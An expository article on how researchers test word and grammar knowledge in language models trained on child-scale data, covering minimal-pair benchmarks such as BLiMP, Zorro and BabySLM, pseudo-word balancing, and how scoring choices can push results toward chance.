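# Measuring word and grammar knowledge in language models trained on child-scale data, and reading chance-level results

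## Child-scale language models and forced-choice tests

A language model is a computer program that estimates the probability of each possible next piece of text, given the text before it. Researchers make one by running a neural network over a body of text, the training corpus, and adjusting the network's internal numbers (its parameters) to improve its predictions. Commercial models learn this way from trillions of words. A smaller branch of research trains models on about as much language as a young child hears, then tests which words and grammar rules they have learned. Researchers usually do this by giving a model two closely matched strings, one correct and one incorrect, and checking which it assigns the higher probability. Guessing would give the right answer half the time, and many child-scale models do not do much better.

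Part of the interest in child-scale models comes from an old dispute in linguistics. Children learn the grammar of their language from limited evidence, and Noam Chomsky argued that they could not do so without inborn constraints on what a grammar can be. A network that learned the rules without such constraints would be evidence against this argument. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, point out that this holds only if the network saw no more examples than a child does, which rules out the large commercial models. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, conclude from the middling scores of models trained on 100 million words or fewer that these models have not refuted Chomsky. It therefore matters whether a low score reflects a weakness in the model or a flaw in the test.

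### How a model gives a probability to a string

The units that a model reads and predicts are its tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character. To get the probability of a whole string, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it:

P(w₁ w₂ w₃) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂)

Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.05 at the start of a sentence, "dragon" 0.001 after "the", and "says" 0.02 after "the dragon" (these numbers are invented). Multiplying them gives the string "the dragon says" a probability of one in a million. If the model gives "says" a very low probability after "the", the string "the says dragon" might have a probability of one in ten billion. Because such products quickly become very small, researchers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead and call the sum the string's log-probability.

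Models that learn from sound have no tokens, so they must first create them. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (Räsänen, 2026) describes how a model called STELA does this. One network takes in raw audio and learns to distinguish the true continuation of a recording from false ones drawn from other moments. A clustering algorithm then sorts that network's internal states into numbered classes, which turns a stretch of speech into a sequence of numbers. A second network learns to predict the next number, so it can assign a probability to a spoken word in the same way that a text model does to a typed one.

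Researchers can therefore test a model without giving it any instructions. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) argue that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical underestimates what it has learned, because the answer also depends on whether it has learned what "grammatical" means and how to respond to a question. They imagine a model that never met the word in training, which could have the same grasp of sentence structure as any other and still be unable to answer. A model trained on talk with toddlers is probably close to that case. Researchers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on labelled examples of the task, but the result then mixes what the model had learned before with what it learned from the extra examples. Comparing two probabilities avoids both problems, because the model already produces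 probabilities.

### How much language is child-scale

*BabySLM* (Lavechin, Sy and colleagues, 2023), a set of word and sentence tests for language models trained on child-scale data, relies on estimates that American English-learning children hear between 300 and 1,000 hours of speech a year. A child at the top of that range has heard about 3,000 hours by the age of three. To convert hours into words, the paper uses a corpus of 128 hours of transcribed speech, which contains 1.2 million words, or roughly 9,400 words an hour. At that rate, children hear 2.8 to 9.4 million words a year. Wilcox and colleagues, working from other studies, give 3 to 7 million words a year and up to 100 million by the age of twelve.

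These figures are accurate to within an order of magnitude, but probably not much more precise than that. Bazin and colleagues cite about 50 million words by age five, or 10 million a year, which is above both ranges. The conversion applies to hours of speech with the silences removed. An hour of all-day recording in a family home contains far fewer words.

The best-known budgets come from the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the 2026 rules, which keep the earlier limits of 100 million words in the main track and 10 million in the smaller one. At Wilcox and colleagues' rates, a child hears 10 million words in one and a half to three and a half years, and 100 million by around the start of adolescence. Models may also train on their text about ten times, so a model in the main track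 can process a billion words, including repeats. Bazin and colleagues object that a child hears each sentence only once.

"Child-scale" can therefore mean anything up to 100 million words or about 3,000 hours of speech. Large models train on 10¹² to 10¹³ words, according to Feng, Tan and Frank's *Baby Scale* (2026). Many of the studies with the most lifelike data use an amount near or below the bottom of the child's range. The 1.2 million words mentioned above are what a child hears in seven weeks to five months.

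Five sources of training data come up again and again:

- CHILDES is an archive of transcripts from many separate studies of children's conversations. Its English part has about 29 million words. Researchers often treat it as child-directed speech, meaning what adults say to children, though a significant share of it is the children's own talk.
- Providence consists of recordings of six American children with their parents at home. It is the source of the 128 hours, and because Lavechin and colleagues prepared it as audio, as phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and as written words, they could train different kinds of model on the same material.
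- SEEDLingS is a collection of long-form recordings, made by devices that children wore through the day, from 61 American English families. Lavechin and colleagues extracted 1,024 hours of adult speech from it, with all the distance, noise and overlapping voices of ordinary life.
- BabyView contains video from cameras that young children wore at home. Its 2026.1 release gave Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, 4.67 million words of English after filtering.
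- The BabyLM corpora are mixtures of 100 million and 10 million words. The larger one now has 28.4 million words from CHILDES and 25.5 million from children's stories, with most of the rest from film subtitles and Simple English Wikipedia.

The BabyView transcripts come from speech recognition software, and *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) reports a word error rate of 0.35, or about one error for every three words. Counts of hours also need care because they differ between studies. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) lists 673 hours of speech in 863 hours of BabyView video, whereas the 2025 study, which kept only monolingual English-speaking families, had 325 hours of speech.

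It is easier to match the amount of language children hear than the kind. Researchers often describe their corpora as "developmentally plausible", but Bazin and colleagues find no agreement on what that requires. The winner of the 10-million-word track in the third BabyLM Challenge used no child-directed speech.

### One test for words, one for grammar

In this research, lexical knowledge means knowing which forms are words of the language, and syntactic knowledge means knowing how words may combine. Lavechin and colleagues test lexical knowledge with pairs such as "cookie" and "kootie", where the second is a pseudo-word, an invented form that follows the sound patterns of English. They test syntactic knowledge with pairs such as "The prince needs the princess" and "The prince need the princess". Both are minimal pairs, meaning that the two members differ in one respect and only one is a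 real word or a grammatical sentence. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the higher probability to the correct member. A model can pass the lexical test without knowing what the words mean.

The word test was originally designed for people. Psychologists had long used lexical decision, in which a person sees one string of letters and says whether it is a word. Baddeley, Emslie and Nimmo-Smith (1993), in *The Spot-the-Word test*, instead showed people a word and a non-word together and asked them to pick the word. They wanted to estimate a patient's intelligence before an illness, and they used vocabulary because it declines little with age. They collected norms from 224 people, whose scores on two parallel versions of the test correlated at 0.88.

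In *Comparing Character-level Neural Language Models Using a Lexical Decision Task*, Le Godais, Linzen and Dupoux (2017) brought the forced-choice format to language models. They first looked for a probability threshold that would separate words from non-words. But a string's probability depends heavily on its length, and even after correcting for length they could not find a threshold that worked well. They then paired each word with a non-word of similar length and spelling, which removed the need for a threshold. Their networks predicted text one character at a time and learned from part of a 10-million-word collection of books. Given enough parameters, the networks picked the real word with high accuracy, though they had not been trained to do so. A simple model that had only the frequencies of single letters scored 49.6%, which suggests that unusual letters did not make the non-words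 easy to identify. In *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025), models that read characters do well on the same task, while models that read larger chunks of words do worse.

Grammar tests descend from the acceptability judgment, in which linguists ask a native speaker, or themselves, whether a sentence sounds right. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) adapted it for language models in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. They gave a model the beginning of a sentence, compared its probabilities for the singular and plural forms of the verb, and counted an error when the wrong form was more probable. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", English requires "are" because the subject is "keys", but a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will prefer "is". Later tests mostly compare the probabilities of whole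 sentences.

### Why the strings come in pairs

Probability and grammaticality are different things, as Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was meant to show: the sentence is wildly improbable and perfectly grammatical. Hu and colleagues explain why a comparison within a pair can still be informative. They treat each string as the product of a message m that somebody wants to express and a variable g that records whether the speaker expressed it grammatically:

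P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over all m and g

Suppose speakers make an error with a small probability ε, and there are K equally likely errors. Ignoring other messages that might produce the same strings, the grammatical sentence has a probability of about P(m) × (1 − ε), and a version with one particular error has about P(m) × (1 − ε) × ε/K. The ratio of the first to the second is K/ε, which is large and doesn't depend on P(m). The grammatical sentence should therefore have the higher probability, however strange the message is.

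That holds only if both sentences in a pair express the same message. Hu and colleagues contrast "Cordelia went to the store herself" with the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself". Sentences about "he" are so much more common than sentences about Cordelia that a good model might give the second sentence the higher probability. They also found that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon. An error like that is weak evidence about the model's grammar.

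Some linguists reject the method altogether. Evelina Leivada and colleagues argue that people can judge a sentence without seeing a matched alternative, so a model that needs one already differs from people. They also argue that if probability tracked grammar, some threshold would separate good sentences from bad. Hu and colleagues reply that their own account predicts no clean threshold, because messages vary so much in probability. This reply justifies using pairs, but neither it nor a score on minimal pairs shows that a model could judge a single sentence as a speaker does.

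### What a score of 50% can mean

A scorer with no information about which member of a pair is correct will choose correctly half the time on average, so the chance level for pairs is nominally 50%. Scores can also fall below chance. Linzen and colleagues' language model made errors on fewer than 7% of all sentences, most of which were easy. On the hardest ones, where several nouns of the wrong number stood between subject and verb, it did worse than chance because it consistently followed a misleading cue. A model that follows such a cue could average 50% without guessing if the test has equal numbers of pairs where the cue helps and pairs where it hurts.

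A similar doubt applies to the word test. When Lavechin and colleagues trained STELA on the SEEDLingS recordings, its accuracy on word pairs stayed at chance. The training audio was full of distant, mumbled and overlapping speech, while the test items were clear synthetic voices. The model may have learned no words, or it may have learned something about how words sound in noisy speech that the test could not detect with synthetic voices. A score near 50% is consistent with both explanations, so distinguishing between them requires further evidence.

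## Choosing and building the test pairs

If the incorrect member of a pair contains rarer sounds or words than the correct one, a model can choose correctly without the knowledge being tested. A model can also fail for reasons that have little to do with grammar if the items use words it has never seen. Most of the work of building a test set goes into preventing these two problems.

### From a real word to a pseudo-word

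A random string such as "xkqz" makes a poor pseudo-word, because a model could reject it just by knowing which letters go together in English. Two word tests for models that learn from speech, sWUGGY and the lexical half of BabySLM, therefore take their pseudo-words from *Wuggy* (2010), a program by Emmanuel Keuleers and Marc Brysbaert. The program takes a real word as a template and splits each syllable into the consonants before the vowel, the vowel, and any consonants after it. It then generates strings with the same structure and similar transition frequencies, meaning that their neighboring parts occur together in the language about as often as the template's do. For example, it can turn "brick" into "blick", which starts with a different pair of consonants that is also common in English.

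*The Zero Resource Speech Benchmark 2021* (Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2020) presents sWUGGY, a test built for models trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of 960 hours of audiobooks. It has 20,000 test pairs and another 5,000 for development, each matching a real word that occurs in LibriSpeech with a pseudo-word. A companion set of the same size uses real words that do not occur there. A model that scores above 50% on the companion set must be relying on sound patterns or on related words, since the words themselves were not in its training data.

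A computer voice reads the items aloud and may mispronounce invented words. Nguyen and colleagues developed a check for this using 100 sample pairs and a native speaker's comments. They convert each item's phonemes into spelling and back again, and keep a pair only if the phonemes of both items are unchanged.

Lavechin and colleagues object that tests of this kind use the vocabulary of books, including "zirconium" and "tercentenary". For BabySLM, they listed the words in the American English part of CHILDES and removed any that were in neither of two dictionaries, such as "insectasaurus". That left 28,000 words, and 18,000 remained after the later steps. Each is paired with about five pseudo-words on average, which makes over 90,000 pairs. Lavechin and colleagues average the results for each word before averaging across words, so every word counts equally, however many pseudo-words it has.

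This vocabulary is closer to a child's experience, but it is still very large. It pools the talk of many families. If a model is trained on only one part of CHILDES, such as the six families in Providence, its training data will contain only some of the words, which could partly explain a low score.

### Why the sounds need balancing

Lavechin and colleagues print five pseudo-words for "cookie": "kootie", "koonie", "rootie", "roodie" and "boonie". Each keeps the vowels of "cookie" and changes one or both consonants. Suppose that t and n each make up 6% of English phonemes, k 4%, r and d 3% each, and b 1% (these figures are invented). Since the vowels are the same, one can compare the forms by multiplying the percentages of their two consonants.

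| Form | Consonants | Product | Compared with "cookie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cookie | k, k | 16 | |
| kootie | k, t | 24 | more probable |
| koonie | k, n | 24 | more probable |
| rootie | r, t | 18 | more probable |
| roodie | r, d | 9 | less probable |
| boonie | b, n | 6 | less probable |

A scorer that had only these percentages and no other information about English would score 100% when "cookie" is paired with "roodie" or "boonie", and 0% when it is paired with any of the other three. On a test made mostly of pseudo-words with rare sounds, this scorer would appear to have a vocabulary. If most of the pseudo-words had common sounds instead, even a model that has learned some words could score below 50%. If the test keeps two pseudo-words of each kind, the scorer gets 50%, which is the right result for a scorer with no vocabulary.

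Lavechin and colleagues balance the pseudo-words in this way for single phonemes (unigrams) and for pairs of neighbouring phonemes (bigrams). They drop a word if its pseudo-words are all more probable or all less probable than the word itself, which removes words with unusually rare or common sounds. The balance can only be approximate for a word with an odd number of pseudo-words, such as "cookie" if the five printed are the full set.

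With one pseudo-word per word, Nguyen and colleagues have to balance across pairs instead. They try to make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ | share of pairs in which the real word has the higher score − 0.5 |, over all the unigram and bigram scores

Their program picks a word at random, tries one of its candidate pseudo-words, and recalculates the sum for all the pairs chosen so far. If the sum has risen, the program tries another candidate, and if every candidate raises the sum, it picks one at random. On the first version of the test, the simple scores were very close to 50% accurate overall, but they still did better on short words and common words than on the rest. Nguyen and colleagues then grouped the words by length and frequency and ran the procedure within each group.

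*The Zero Resource Speech Challenge 2021* (Dunbar, Bernard and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting pseudo-words as having the same phoneme frequencies as the words on average. The procedure ensures only that the real word has the higher score in about half the pairs, so the two members of a pair can still differ a good deal. It also does not control sequences of three or more phonemes.

A model that has learned which English sounds are common and which tend to occur next to each other, but has learned no words, should score about 50% on a balanced set. A model that scores at chance may therefore still have learned quite a lot about the sound of English.

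Length and frequency affect difficulty even after balancing. Nguyen and colleagues' best speech model did better on longer words and on more frequent ones. They suggest that a short pseudo-word such as "tup" could still become "tuple" or "tupperware", whereas the first few sounds of "rhanoceros" already rule out a real word. The same model will therefore score differently on word sets with different mixtures of lengths.

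### From a template to a thousand sentences

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known set of sentence pairs in English. It has 67 paradigms of 1,000 pairs each, grouped into 12 grammatical phenomena. For each paradigm, a linguist wrote a template that fixes the order of the phrases in the good and the bad sentence. A program then filled the template from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items, each labelled with the features needed to produce sensible combinations, such as what kind of object a verb can take.

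Warstadt and colleagues chose this method because they needed many ungrammatical sentences, each with exactly one error. Linzen and colleagues instead altered real sentences, switching verbs in Wikipedia text between singular and plural, but Warstadt and colleagues point out that this approach does not extend beyond agreement.

Both sentences in a BLiMP pair have the same length, since length affects a string's probability. Warstadt and colleagues count length in vocabulary entries, so "visit" and "drop by" each count as one. BLiMP contrasts "broke" with "broken" but never with "breaked", because some models' vocabularies can't represent "breaked".

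To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues asked 20 people to choose the better sentence in five pairs from each paradigm, which covered 335 of the 67,000 pairs. The majority agreed with the label 96.4% of the time, and individuals 88.6% of the time, so a model with a perfect score would match the labels more often than people do. Warstadt and colleagues rejected two other paradigms because people disagreed with the labels too often.

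Nguyen and colleagues adapted BLiMP for speech as sBLIMP. They dropped five paradigms and modified nine others so that the sentences would have a natural intonation. They also removed compound words, homophones, and words missing from LibriSpeech. They selected 63,000 test pairs from a pool of 5,000 pairs for each of the 63 remaining paradigms, using the same balancing procedure as for sWUGGY. They could not balance some paradigms with any choice of pairs.

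Two other sets use children's vocabulary. *BabyBERTa* (Huebner, Sulem and colleagues, 2021) introduced Zorro to test a small network, also called BabyBERTa, trained on 5 million words of CHILDES. Zorro covers 11 of BLiMP's 12 phenomena and adds two more, using shorter and simpler templates than BLiMP's. The syntactic half of BabySLM is simpler still. Lavechin and colleagues filled its templates with frequent CHILDES words such as "mom", "cat", "big" and "need".

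| Set | Size | Vocabulary | Example pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 67 paradigms, 1,000 pairs each | over 3,000 items, not selected for children | "Many girls insulted themselves" / "Many girls insulted herself" |
| sBLIMP | 63 paradigms, 63,000 test pairs | BLiMP items that occur in LibriSpeech | "Dogs eat meat" / "Dogs eats meat" |
| Zorro | 23 paradigms, 2,000 pairs each | 571 content words from BabyBERTa's vocabulary | "Where does the bird go?" / "Where does the birds go?" |
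| BabySLM | 6 phenomena, 10,800 pairs | frequent CHILDES words | "The good mom" / "The mom good" |

Scores on these sets are not interchangeable, even for phenomena with the same name. Huebner and colleagues chose which BLiMP paradigms to rebuild for Zorro partly by excluding those on which large models had done badly, so Zorro is easier by design. They did not collect human judgments for Zorro, but assumed that people would agree with its labels about as often as with BLiMP's.

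### Words the model has met

Many of the names and verbs in BLiMP never occur in BabyBERTa's training text. Huebner and colleagues argue that BLiMP therefore underestimates how much grammar models trained on child-directed speech know, and their results allow a rough test of that claim. With the same scoring method throughout, BabyBERTa got 78.0% on Zorro, and a larger network trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia and self-published books got 78.1%. On BLiMP, BabyBERTa fell to 61.6% and the larger network to 74.1%.

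Both networks were tested on the same harder paradigms, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain why one lost 4 points and the other 16. Unfamiliar words are a likely cause. Another possibility is that the second network, trained on twice as much text with more complex sentences, had learned grammar that Zorro does not test. When Huebner and colleagues gave BabyBERTa a much larger token vocabulary, its BLiMP score rose by less than 2 points, which suggests that the words missing from its training text mattered more than how the model split words into tokens.

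Unlike BLiMP, Zorro also controls for word frequency across training corpora. Huebner and colleagues wanted to compare models trained on CHILDES, on news articles rewritten for children, and on Wikipedia. They chose each list of nouns, verbs or adjectives so that the total count of its words was nearly the same in all three. Differences between the models should then come from the kinds of sentence in the training text, not from how often the test words appear in it.

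The choice of test set can decide which model looks better. In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) trained two networks of the same design, one on about 4.3 million words of English from CHILDES and the other on the same amount from Wikipedia. Both scored 61% on BLiMP. The CHILDES model scored higher on Zorro (76% to 69%) but lower on CLAMS (60% to 71%), an older set of subject–verb agreement pairs in several languages.

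The Zorro result is partly due to several of Zorro's paradigms consisting of questions. About 40% of the sentences in CHILDES are questions, compared with 1% or fewer in Wikipedia. A test can therefore match a model's training text in its sentence types as well as its words, and controlling word frequency doesn't remove the match in sentence types.

Padovani and colleagues also criticise Zorro for using only words that are single tokens in BabyBERTa's vocabulary. They argue that a model that has learned agreement well should handle it even when a noun is split into two tokens.

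### Matching items to the training text

CLAMS has its own vocabulary problem. One of its nouns, "author", occurs 673 times in Padovani and colleagues' Wikipedia text and twice in their CHILDES text. They responded with a new set, FIT-CLAMS, which they built in four steps:

1. They kept only word forms that occur in both training texts.
2. From these they took nouns for people and animals, and present-tense verbs in the third person, provided that each occurred in both singular and plural.
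3. They sorted the nouns and verbs into ten frequency bands, spaced logarithmically because a few words are extremely common and most are rare. From each band they picked a noun and a verb by hand, once using the CHILDES frequencies and once using those of Wikipedia.
4. They put the words into the CLAMS templates, changing the noun within each pair and leaving the verb alone: "the farmer next to the guards arrives" against "the farmers next to the guards arrives".

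This produced 16,400 pairs in English and smaller sets in French and German. The English model trained on CHILDES got 63% on both the CHILDES-based and the Wikipedia-based items. The English model trained on Wikipedia got 72% on the CHILDES-based items and 75% on the Wikipedia-based ones. In all three languages, the models trained on Wikipedia still scored higher with frequency controlled.

For the English CHILDES model, the new items raised the score only from 60% to 63%, so unfamiliar words probably explain little of its weak performance on agreement. The French model improved much more, from 64% to 78% on the CHILDES-based items. Padovani and colleagues attribute the general improvement to removing words the models had never seen. But they also switched from scoring the probability of the whole sentence to scoring that of the verb alone, and the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

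A model has seen every test word in training, but may have seen some of them only rarely. For example, "awaits" occurs just twice in the CHILDES text. Each version uses at most ten nouns and ten verbs per language, so the thousands of pairs repeat a small vocabulary. Padovani and colleagues used the range of word frequencies to test whether better models depend less on how common a word is. The correlation was in that direction but weak (r = −0.34, p = 0.10).

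In a later study, *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, the same group (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2026) trained models on child-directed speech, adult conversation, general written English or Wikipedia. They built test pairs from each source by taking sentences held back from training and replacing the main verb with another of the same grammatical form and similar frequency. In one pair, "try" replaces "sit" in "You can sit out here by me on the other stool". Each source supplied 140,000 pairs.

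The model trained on child-directed speech scored 92.9% on pairs from its own source. When the researchers tested models on pairs from a different source, accuracy was no longer high. They give no figures for this check, so the size of the drop is unclear. They take the drop as a sign that the models had learned how verbs behave in one domain and were not exploiting a flaw in how the pairs were made.

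A model that does well on verbs in its own domain can do much worse on verbs in another, so a researcher who ran only the mismatched test might conclude that it had learned little about verbs. Matching the source does not make the test items typical, though. These sentences are 10 to 30 tokens long, while sentences in the child-directed text average under five. The researchers also acknowledge that the replacement verb is sometimes acceptable, which would lower even a perfect model's score.

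### Synthetic and natural voices

All the spoken sets described above use synthetic speech, which lets researchers produce any item, including pseudo-words, and use the same voice for both members of a pair. sWUGGY has four voices and BabySLM ten, half of them male and half female. Lavechin and colleagues reserve two of the ten for development and test on the other eight, so nobody can tune a model to the test voices.

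Natural recordings limit what a test can contain. Nguyen and colleagues made a companion test of word meaning with both synthetic voices and audiobook recordings. The synthetic version had 9,744 word pairs, but the audiobook version had only 3,753 because both words in a pair had to occur in the recordings. This method would not work for a spot-the-word task, because recordings of ordinary speech contain no matched pseudo-words. Trained speakers could read the items aloud, but this would cost more. Synthetic voices do not match home recordings, which was a problem for STELA.

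### Odd sentences and shortcuts

BLiMP's program sometimes produces implausible sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so any difference in probability must come from the grammatical contrast. Huebner and colleagues make Zorro's sentences implausible on purpose, to prevent a model from choosing the right sentence because its words often occur together.

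Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, question whether anyone can rule out an interaction between the strangeness of a sentence and the error in it. They cite evidence that strangeness affects people's judgments even when people choose between two sentences. Their example of a strange sentence from Zorro is "the lie on the foot is flat", in which "lie" is a noun.

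Warstadt and colleagues' reply works well for a model whose probabilities are accurate even in unusual contexts, but it is less convincing for one trained on a few million words. Its training data contains almost nothing like "the lie on the foot", so its preference for "is" or "are" after that phrase may be mostly noise. This noise would pull scores towards 50%, even for a model that handles agreement well in ordinary sentences.

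The other complaint is that sentences from one template have much the same structure. In four of BLiMP's six paradigms for subject–verb agreement, the subject is right next to the verb. In the other two, another noun comes between them, but the subject is always the first noun, so a model could succeed by matching the verb to the first noun.

To test how well such shortcuts work, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote a simple rule for every paradigm, using only the position or presence of particular words or endings. One Zorro rule is to choose the sentence whose third-last item is "the", counting the question mark. Another is to choose the sentence that contains "more" or "fewer". The rules averaged 84% accuracy on BLiMP and 94% on Zorro, with perfect scores on 14 of Zorro's 23 paradigms.

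Nobody suggests that a network contains these exact rules, and the people who wrote the rules could look at the test items as they worked. Still, the result means that on many paradigms a high score is weak evidence of grammatical knowledge. It casts less doubt on low scores, because a model that scores near 50% on a paradigm with an easy shortcut has found neither the grammatical rule nor the shortcut.

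### A set built by hand

As an alternative, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend LI-Adger, a collection of examples from theoretical linguistics. It has 519 sentence types, 300 from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and 219 from a textbook by David Adger. Each type has eight plausible, hand-written sentences with the same structure but different words. Large groups of native speakers rated each sentence on its own, so the set records how good or bad each one sounds as well as which member of a pair is better. The average rating, in units of standard deviation, is 1.45 for "John tried to win" and −0.87 for "John tried himself to win".

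Vázquez Martínez and colleagues arranged the sentences into 2,391 minimal pairs and tested BabyBERTa and several larger networks on them. The gap between each model and people was larger than the gap usually found on BLiMP. A model that predicts each word from only the previous two, with a correction for word frequency, did about as well as BabyBERTa. But this simpler model had learned from 100 million words, about 20 times as many as BabyBERTa got from CHILDES, so the result counts less against BabyBERTa.

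The groups of eight sentences also made it possible to test how much word choice affected judgments. A judgment based on structure should change little when the words change. People's ratings varied within a group by 0.29 standard deviations on average, while the networks' scores varied by 0.45 to 0.55. The networks were more sensitive to word choice than people were, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

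LI-Adger is much smaller than BLiMP or Zorro and does not label its items by phenomenon, as Vázquez Martínez and colleagues acknowledge. Careful writing also does not guarantee a clear contrast. One pair marks "Sarah accurately counted the change" as the bad sentence, yet people rated it 1.21, against 1.23 for "Sarah counted the change accurately". A model that scored 50% on pairs like that would agree with the speakers. The sentences also come from linguistic work on adult language rather than from speech to children, so the set has the vocabulary problem that Zorro and BabySLM were meant to solve.

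## Turning model probabilities into a score

There are several ways to turn a model's token probabilities into one score for a string. The choice of method can change accuracy by more than 15 points for the same model and test pairs.

### Adding up the tokens

For a model that reads from left to right, the usual score of a string s is its log-probability, the sum over its N tokens:

score(s) = Σ log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁), for n = 1 to N

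The model gets a pair right if the correct member has the higher score. Ties need their own rule, which affects the chance level. Tokens that both strings share at the start contribute equally to both scores, so for "The girls giggle" and "The girls giggles" only the verb and whatever follows it matter.

Some researchers therefore score only the point where the strings diverge. Warstadt and colleagues describe two ways to do this for BLiMP. One compares the probabilities of two words after the same beginning, such as "giggle" and "giggles" after "The girls". The other compares the probability of the same word after two beginnings, such as "giggle" after "The girls" and after "The girl", which leaves out the probabilities of the nouns themselves. Padovani and colleagues needed the second method for FIT-CLAMS because the nouns in their pairs differ and one may be more common.

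### When summing and averaging disagree

Each extra token multiplies the probability of a string by a number below one, so a sum tends to favour the string with fewer tokens. A common remedy is to divide by the number of tokens:

mean score(s) = (1/N) × Σ log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

*CxMP* (2026), a test of grammatical constructions and their meanings, uses this average. In the example below, the two scores give different results. The model has a single token for "giggle" but splits "giggles" into "gigg" and "les". The probabilities are invented, and their natural logarithms are in brackets.

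| Token | "The girls giggle" | "The girls giggles" |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 (−3.0) | 0.05 (−3.0) |
| girls | 0.001 (−6.9) | 0.001 (−6.9) |
| verb, first token | giggle: 0.002 (−6.2) | gigg: 0.0005 (−7.6) |
| verb, second token | | les: 0.9 (−0.1) |
| Sum | −16.1 | −17.6 |
| Mean | −5.4 | −4.4 |

After "The girls", this model gives "giggle" more than four times the probability of "giggles", so it has the agreement right, and the sum scores the correct sentence higher. The mean scores the incorrect sentence higher because "les", which is almost certain after "gigg", adds almost nothing to the total but still counts as a fourth token in the division.

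*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) found this in real models when it compared the two scores on agreement pairs where the singular verb had two tokens and the plural verb had one. After the early stages of training, the singular always had the higher mean. If that held for every item, averaging would give 100% accuracy with singular subjects and 0% with plural ones. Even a model that handled agreement perfectly would then score 50% on a test with equal numbers of each.

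*Under the Influence* (2026) argues that neither summing nor averaging is neutral, since averaging only replaces a bias towards shorter strings with one that depends on tokenization. Its tokenizer splits "himself" in two but keeps the other reflexive pronouns whole, so summing gave models too much credit on pairs with "himself". Averaging let models pass when they should not have on pairs with words like "ever", which need a negative or similar word elsewhere in the sentence, because that extra word made the grammatical sentence longer.

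For closely matched pairs, the sum still seems the better default because it is the log-probability the model assigns to the string. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) points out that different tokenizations can be seen as different ways of dividing up the same total, whereas dividing by the number of tokens makes the result depend on the tokenizer. Dividing by the number of bytes, an option in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), corrects for length without that dependence.

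Summing has a trap of its own when researchers score only the verb. If a tokenizer splits "giggles" into "giggle" and "s", then

P(giggles) = P(giggle) × P(s | giggle) ≤ P(giggle)

and the singular can never win, whatever the subject. Scoring the next token as well, such as the full stop, avoids this. After "The girl giggle", a model that has learned agreement should find a full stop unlikely, because it expects the "s".

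### Models that fill in blanks

BabyBERTa is a masked model: it learns to fill in hidden tokens using the words on both sides. It therefore has no left-to-right probabilities to add up. The usual substitute is the pseudo-log-likelihood, for which one hides each token in turn and adds up the results:

PLL(s) = Σ log P(wₙ | all the other tokens of s)

This sum isn't the log-probability of the sentence, because each token helps to predict the others, but comparing the sentences in a pair requires only a ranking. Words with several tokens cause a problem here too. Leaving "les" visible makes the hidden "gigg" easier to predict. *AmchiBias* (2026), a test of stereotypes in English and Konkani, uses a variant that also hides the later tokens of the same word.

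Huebner and colleagues mostly used a simpler method. They gave the model the whole sentence with nothing hidden and added up its prediction errors at every position. When they scored the same networks both ways on Zorro, the results differed widely:

| Network and training text | Nothing hidden | One token hidden at a time |
|---|---|---|
| BabyBERTa, CHILDES | 77.9% | 78.0% |
| BabyBERTa with standard masking, CHILDES | 60.5% | 77.6% |
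| RoBERTa, CHILDES | 59.9% | 72.4% |
| RoBERTa, 10 million words of Wikipedia and books | 64.4% | 78.1% |
| RoBERTa, 30 billion words | 82.5% | 90.2% |

Huebner and colleagues based BabyBERTa on RoBERTa, a larger network, but changed the masking used in training. In standard masking, a tenth of the words that a model has to predict stay visible, so the model can get those right by copying them. It can then also copy when it is given a complete sentence, which makes its probabilities less informative about grammar. BabyBERTa never has to predict a visible word, so it doesn't learn to copy.

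Huebner and colleagues present this change in training as the most important reason for BabyBERTa's success, but their own comparison supports a weaker claim. When scored with one token hidden at a time, the version trained with standard masking comes within half a point of BabyBERTa, so it had learned about as much of the grammar that Zorro tests. Anyone who saw only its 60.5% score would probably have concluded that it had learned very little.

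### Scores for recordings

For speech, Nguyen and colleagues require only a pseudo-probability, which is any non-negative number a model assigns to a recording, without the requirement that these numbers add up to one over all possible recordings. Like STELA, their models first turn the audio into a sequence of discovered units q₁ … q_T, in their case one for every hundredth of a second. For left-to-right models, the formula is the same as for text.

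Their masked models need a different method. The same unit often repeats many times in a row, so a model could guess a single hidden unit from its neighbours. Nguyen and colleagues hide a longer span each time, and move it along in steps of Δ:

PP(q₁ … q_T) = Π P(qᵢ … qᵢ₊ₘ | all the other units), for i = 1, 1 + Δ, 1 + 2Δ, …

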